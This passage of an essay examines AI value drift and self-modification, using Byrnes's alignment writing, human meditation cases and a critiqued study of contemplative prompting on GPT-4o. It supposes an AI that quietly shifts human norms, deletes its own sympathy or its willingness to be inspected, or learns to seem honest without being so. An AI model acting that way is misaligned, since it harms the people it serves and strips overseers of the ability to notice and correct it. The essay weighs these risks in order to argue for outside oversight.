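### Relying on the AI's foresight

Byrnes's own plan depends on something like Omohundro's argument. He calls the choice between locking in an AI's values and leaving them open the "value drift dilemma". He also describes a related dilemma about training. Suppose people label an AI's statements as honest or dishonest, and it learns from the labels. If it keeps learning from them forever, it will eventually meet situations in which the labels are no longer accurate, and learn the wrong lesson. If it stops, its old lessons may lose their meaning as its understanding of the world changes.

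Byrnes dislikes every option, but he notes that human societies face the same dilemmas and mostly leave their values open to change. He tentatively prefers doing the same with an AI and trusting it to use foresight to preserve the values that matter to it.

Byrnes presents the main objection as a debate with himself. An AI might want people to be as blissful as possible but also want to follow their norms. Without ever breaking a norm, it could gradually shift the norms until they permitted the heroin drips. His optimistic side replies that human culture drifts because nobody is in charge of it, whereas a single very powerful AI could notice the pattern and object to it. Byrnes concludes that this failure is possible but not inevitable. In a footnote, he says that an AI might later undo its designers' choices by modifying itself, but that his plans should remain stable if they work at all,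 though he "didn't think about it too carefully".

A planner does seem to have foresight that a culture lacks. But individual people have foresight too, and it fails them when a change affects the faculties they would need to detect it. Sogyal's students could have noticed that they were tolerating more and more if they had not learned to dismiss their disgust. An AI that had slightly weakened its sympathy would be relying on that weaker sympathy to notice that something was wrong.

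### Choices whose results nobody can imagine

The philosopher L. A. Paul doubts that people can foresee what some choices will be like for them. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), she imagines someone who can become a vampire and whose friends have all done so. The friends say it is wonderful, but that no human can understand what it is like. This person can't work out how much they would enjoy it without becoming a vampire. They also can't simply rely on their present preferences, because becoming a vampire would change them. Paul thinks that having a first child is similar. She suggests that people can still choose reasonably by asking whether they want to discover who they would become.

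Approving of a change afterward doesn't show that it was good, either. Byrnes notes that most people who reach awakening are pleased they did, but that if he brainwashed himself into wanting only paperclips, he would be pleased with that decision too.

Paul's problem is harder for the person choosing than for everyone else. A woman considering years of intensive meditation may be unable to imagine awakening, but her husband mainly needs to know whether she will still listen to him, and the partners of other meditators could tell him something about that. Similarly, an AI's overseers don't need to know what an edit would feel like to the AI, if it would feel like anything, as long as they can observe how edited copies treat people. Curiosity about who one might become is also a poor reason to make such a change when other people bear the risk.

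Other philosophers have asked which changes in values are acceptable, given that some must be. Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) describes a student who takes a music class because she wants to love music that she can't yet fully appreciate. She is working towards a value she doesn't yet have, and she can judge her progress as she goes. Nora Ammann, who has written about value change and AI, argues that a change is illegitimate when it damages someone's ability to steer or correct the process.

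Ammann's test fits the human cases well. A person who attends a compassion course can stop if she dislikes its effects on her. The patients whose withdrawal symptoms drove them back to dopamine agonists had much less control, and Aum's members took LSD under a leader who forbade doubt. For an AI, the test suggests that the most dangerous edits are those that change a value and also weaken the means by which the change might be noticed, such as an internal check or the AI's willingness to let people inspect it.

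### An AI without a sense of self

In the reply to a reader where he assumed that people in PNSE are about as kind as others, Byrnes also wrote that a superintelligence might almost inevitably end up in that state, though he wasn't sure. If it did, he would want this to happen early, while people could still control the AI, in case something strange happened during the change.

He did not say why it might be inevitable, but on his account awakening corrects a mistake in the brain's model of itself, and a very capable AI would probably correct such mistakes.

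Observing the AI early would be sensible, partly because it might be a poor judge of the result. Byrnes's post *[Intuitive self-models] 6. Awakening / Enlightenment / PNSE* quotes Martin's finding that each new form of PNSE brought a changed worldview and a tremendous sense of certainty. People who had known only one form often insisted that those who described another were not experiencing PNSE at all.

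The change might also reduce useful worry. Byrnes thinks it plausible that Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, had unusually low anxiety. Byrnes suggests that Bankman-Fried and his many victims would have been better off if the thought of getting caught had troubled him more. An AI that removed its worry about being wrong could therefore become more dangerous to people even if its sympathy stayed the same.

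### Contemplative AI

Some researchers want to give AI systems contemplative insights on purpose. Laukkonen, Inglis and colleagues (2025), in *Contemplative Wisdom for Superalignment*, argue that rules imposed from outside will fail once an AI is clever enough to get round them, so its outlook should itself lead it to behave well. They propose four principles taken mainly from Buddhism:

- **Mindfulness:** the AI continuously monitors its own reasoning, so that it notices harmful goals as they form.
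- **Emptiness:** it treats all its beliefs and goals as provisional, so that it doesn't pursue any one of them rigidly.
- **Non-duality:** it stops drawing a sharp line between itself and others, so that it has no rival to exploit.
- **Boundless care:** it cares about the flourishing of all beings, without favourites.

They tested the idea on GPT-4o, a language model that OpenAI released in 2024 and has since followed with much stronger ones. They took 100 harmful requests from a safety benchmark called AILuminate, such as a student asking for help cheating on a test. GPT-4o answered each request seven times, once as usual and six times after instructions based on the principles. "Prior relaxation", in the table, was a version of emptiness in which the model first listed its own biases and the harm its answer might do. A copy of GPT-4o then scored every answer out of 100.

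| Instructions | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4 | – |
| Emptiness | 64.7 | 5.2 (could be zero) |
| Prior relaxation | 68.9 | 9.4 |
| Mindfulness | 69.4 | 10.0 |
| Non-duality | 71.3 | 11.8 |
| Boundless care | 71.6 | 12.2 |
| All four principles | 74.7 | 15.3 |

The effect size for all four principles together was 0.96, large by the usual standards and far larger than in the trials of human meditators. But the test resembles a meditation trial in which the teacher marks the students' kindness. The instructions told the model to be compassionate, and the marking scheme gave 15% of the score for an empathetic tone, 15% for depth of wisdom and 10% for constructive guidance, but only 20% for avoiding harm. If the overall score followed those weights, a rise of about 38 points on the first three would produce the whole gain, even if the answers were no safer.

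The request for help with cheating shows how this could happen. Without instructions, GPT-4o said it couldn't help. With the instructions about boundless care, it sympathised with the student's stress and suggested emailing the teacher and using the remaining hours well. The longer reply is more helpful, but neither helps the student cheat.

There was also no active control, such as a plain instruction to think carefully and avoid harm. Prior relaxation comes closest, since most of its questions could appear in any ethics course, and it produced more than half of the full gain. So part of the benefit may come from making the model pause and consider harm, rather than from anything distinctively contemplative.

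A more basic objection is that the instructions did not change the model's internal settings, so without them it would go back to answering as before. Laukkonen and colleagues acknowledge this by calling the method "extrinsic", and they hope to build the principles into the system itself. They suggest doing this through its architecture, by training it on a written charter of contemplative values, or by rewarding it whenever its reasoning shows the four qualities.

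Rewarding such reasoning could train an AI to sound wise. Byrnes similarly argues that an AI probably learns to seem honest more easily than to be honest, because people's immediate reactions depend on how it seems. Laukkonen and colleagues accept that an AI might follow a charter superficially, and compare this to the pitfalls of contemplative practice. The husband who answered his wife's complaint with talk of acceptance had also learned the vocabulary superficially.

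The proposal also suggests that an AI that understands how everything is interconnected will naturally look after everyone. The human evidence for this is poor. The Tibetan monastics who rejected the idea of a lasting self were the least willing to give up their medicine, and wartime Zen writers used the same doctrine to praise obedient soldiers. It therefore makes sense for the proposal to include care as a separate principle instead of deriving it from emptiness.

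### Later work on compassionate models

Later studies have only partly filled these gaps. *Toward Contemplative LLM* (2026) proposes a framework for testing such methods, starting with mental health, and says it is still difficult to assess whether contemplative principles make models better aligned with human values. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that contemplative instructions and dialogue changed the worldviews models expressed, and could make them safer without making them refuse more harmless requests. That matters because a model can look safe by refusing everything. But the study doesn't establish that the change in worldview caused the improvement, since the instructions could have produced each separately.

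*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) comes nearer to changing a model's dispositions. The researchers trained a model on documents meant to instil compassion rather than particular behaviours. They define compassion as consistently choosing what creates welfare and avoids harm for a wide range of beings. They argue that such training reaches parts of a model that represent its beliefs, whereas ordinary fine-tuning mostly affects how it behaves in particular contexts. However, they couldn't cleanly compare the two methods, because full training requires too much computing power.

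Their aim also conflicts with Byrnes's. He leans toward making an AI care specifically about people, and letting animals benefit as far as people want them to. An AI whose compassion extended to every animal might decide that people had to stop farming. Whoever designs an AI's sympathy has to decide whose suffering counts, a question that also divided Gandhi from his family.

In all these experiments, people rather than the model chose the change, so the experiments are more like schooling than like a monk's decision to change himself.

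### Where the comparison breaks down

Most of the human evidence comes from people who already cared about others when they chose these practices, but the AI that Byrnes imagines starts out callous. If the practices mainly strengthen the motives people already have, that evidence is a poor guide to how such an AI would use the power to change itself. Designers can, however, choose an AI's initial motives, which a meditation teacher cannot do for a student.

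Human sympathy develops in a human body, among people who can reward or punish one another. Byrnes worries that decency may depend on at least a slim chance of getting caught, which a vastly more powerful AI might not face. He cites Lee Kuan Yew, who led Singapore for 30 years, as someone who held great power and stayed fairly sane and humble. Sasaki and Sogyal are examples of the opposite. Byrnes thinks pride in one's own virtue can survive extreme power, but only if it forms in the right way. He also thinks designers might find and adjust whatever makes people need occasional accountability.

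Byrnes expects brain-like AGI to think perhaps 100 times faster than people. At that rate, the nine months of the ReSource programme would take less than three days, and thirty years in a monastery would take about four months. An AI's overseers might have only a few days to notice a change like the one a wife sees over years as her husband becomes distant, so they would need to know beforehand what to look for.

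An AI could save a copy of itself before each edit, which would make its changes easier to reverse than a patient's or a monk's. But after deleting its sympathy, the AI might see no reason to restore it. When Mr. B.'s stimulator ran down, he did not notice that he had stopped caring about Johnny Cash, so he was unlikely to recharge it for the sake of the music. The saved copy is a safeguard only if someone else holds it and can tell when to use it.

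People can't directly change the source of their sympathy, which limits how much better or worse they can make themselves. The mother in Britton's study who felt nothing for her children still knew she had lost something. An AI that could rewrite its reward function might delete both its sympathy and its wish to have any. We have no record of a human making that kind of change.
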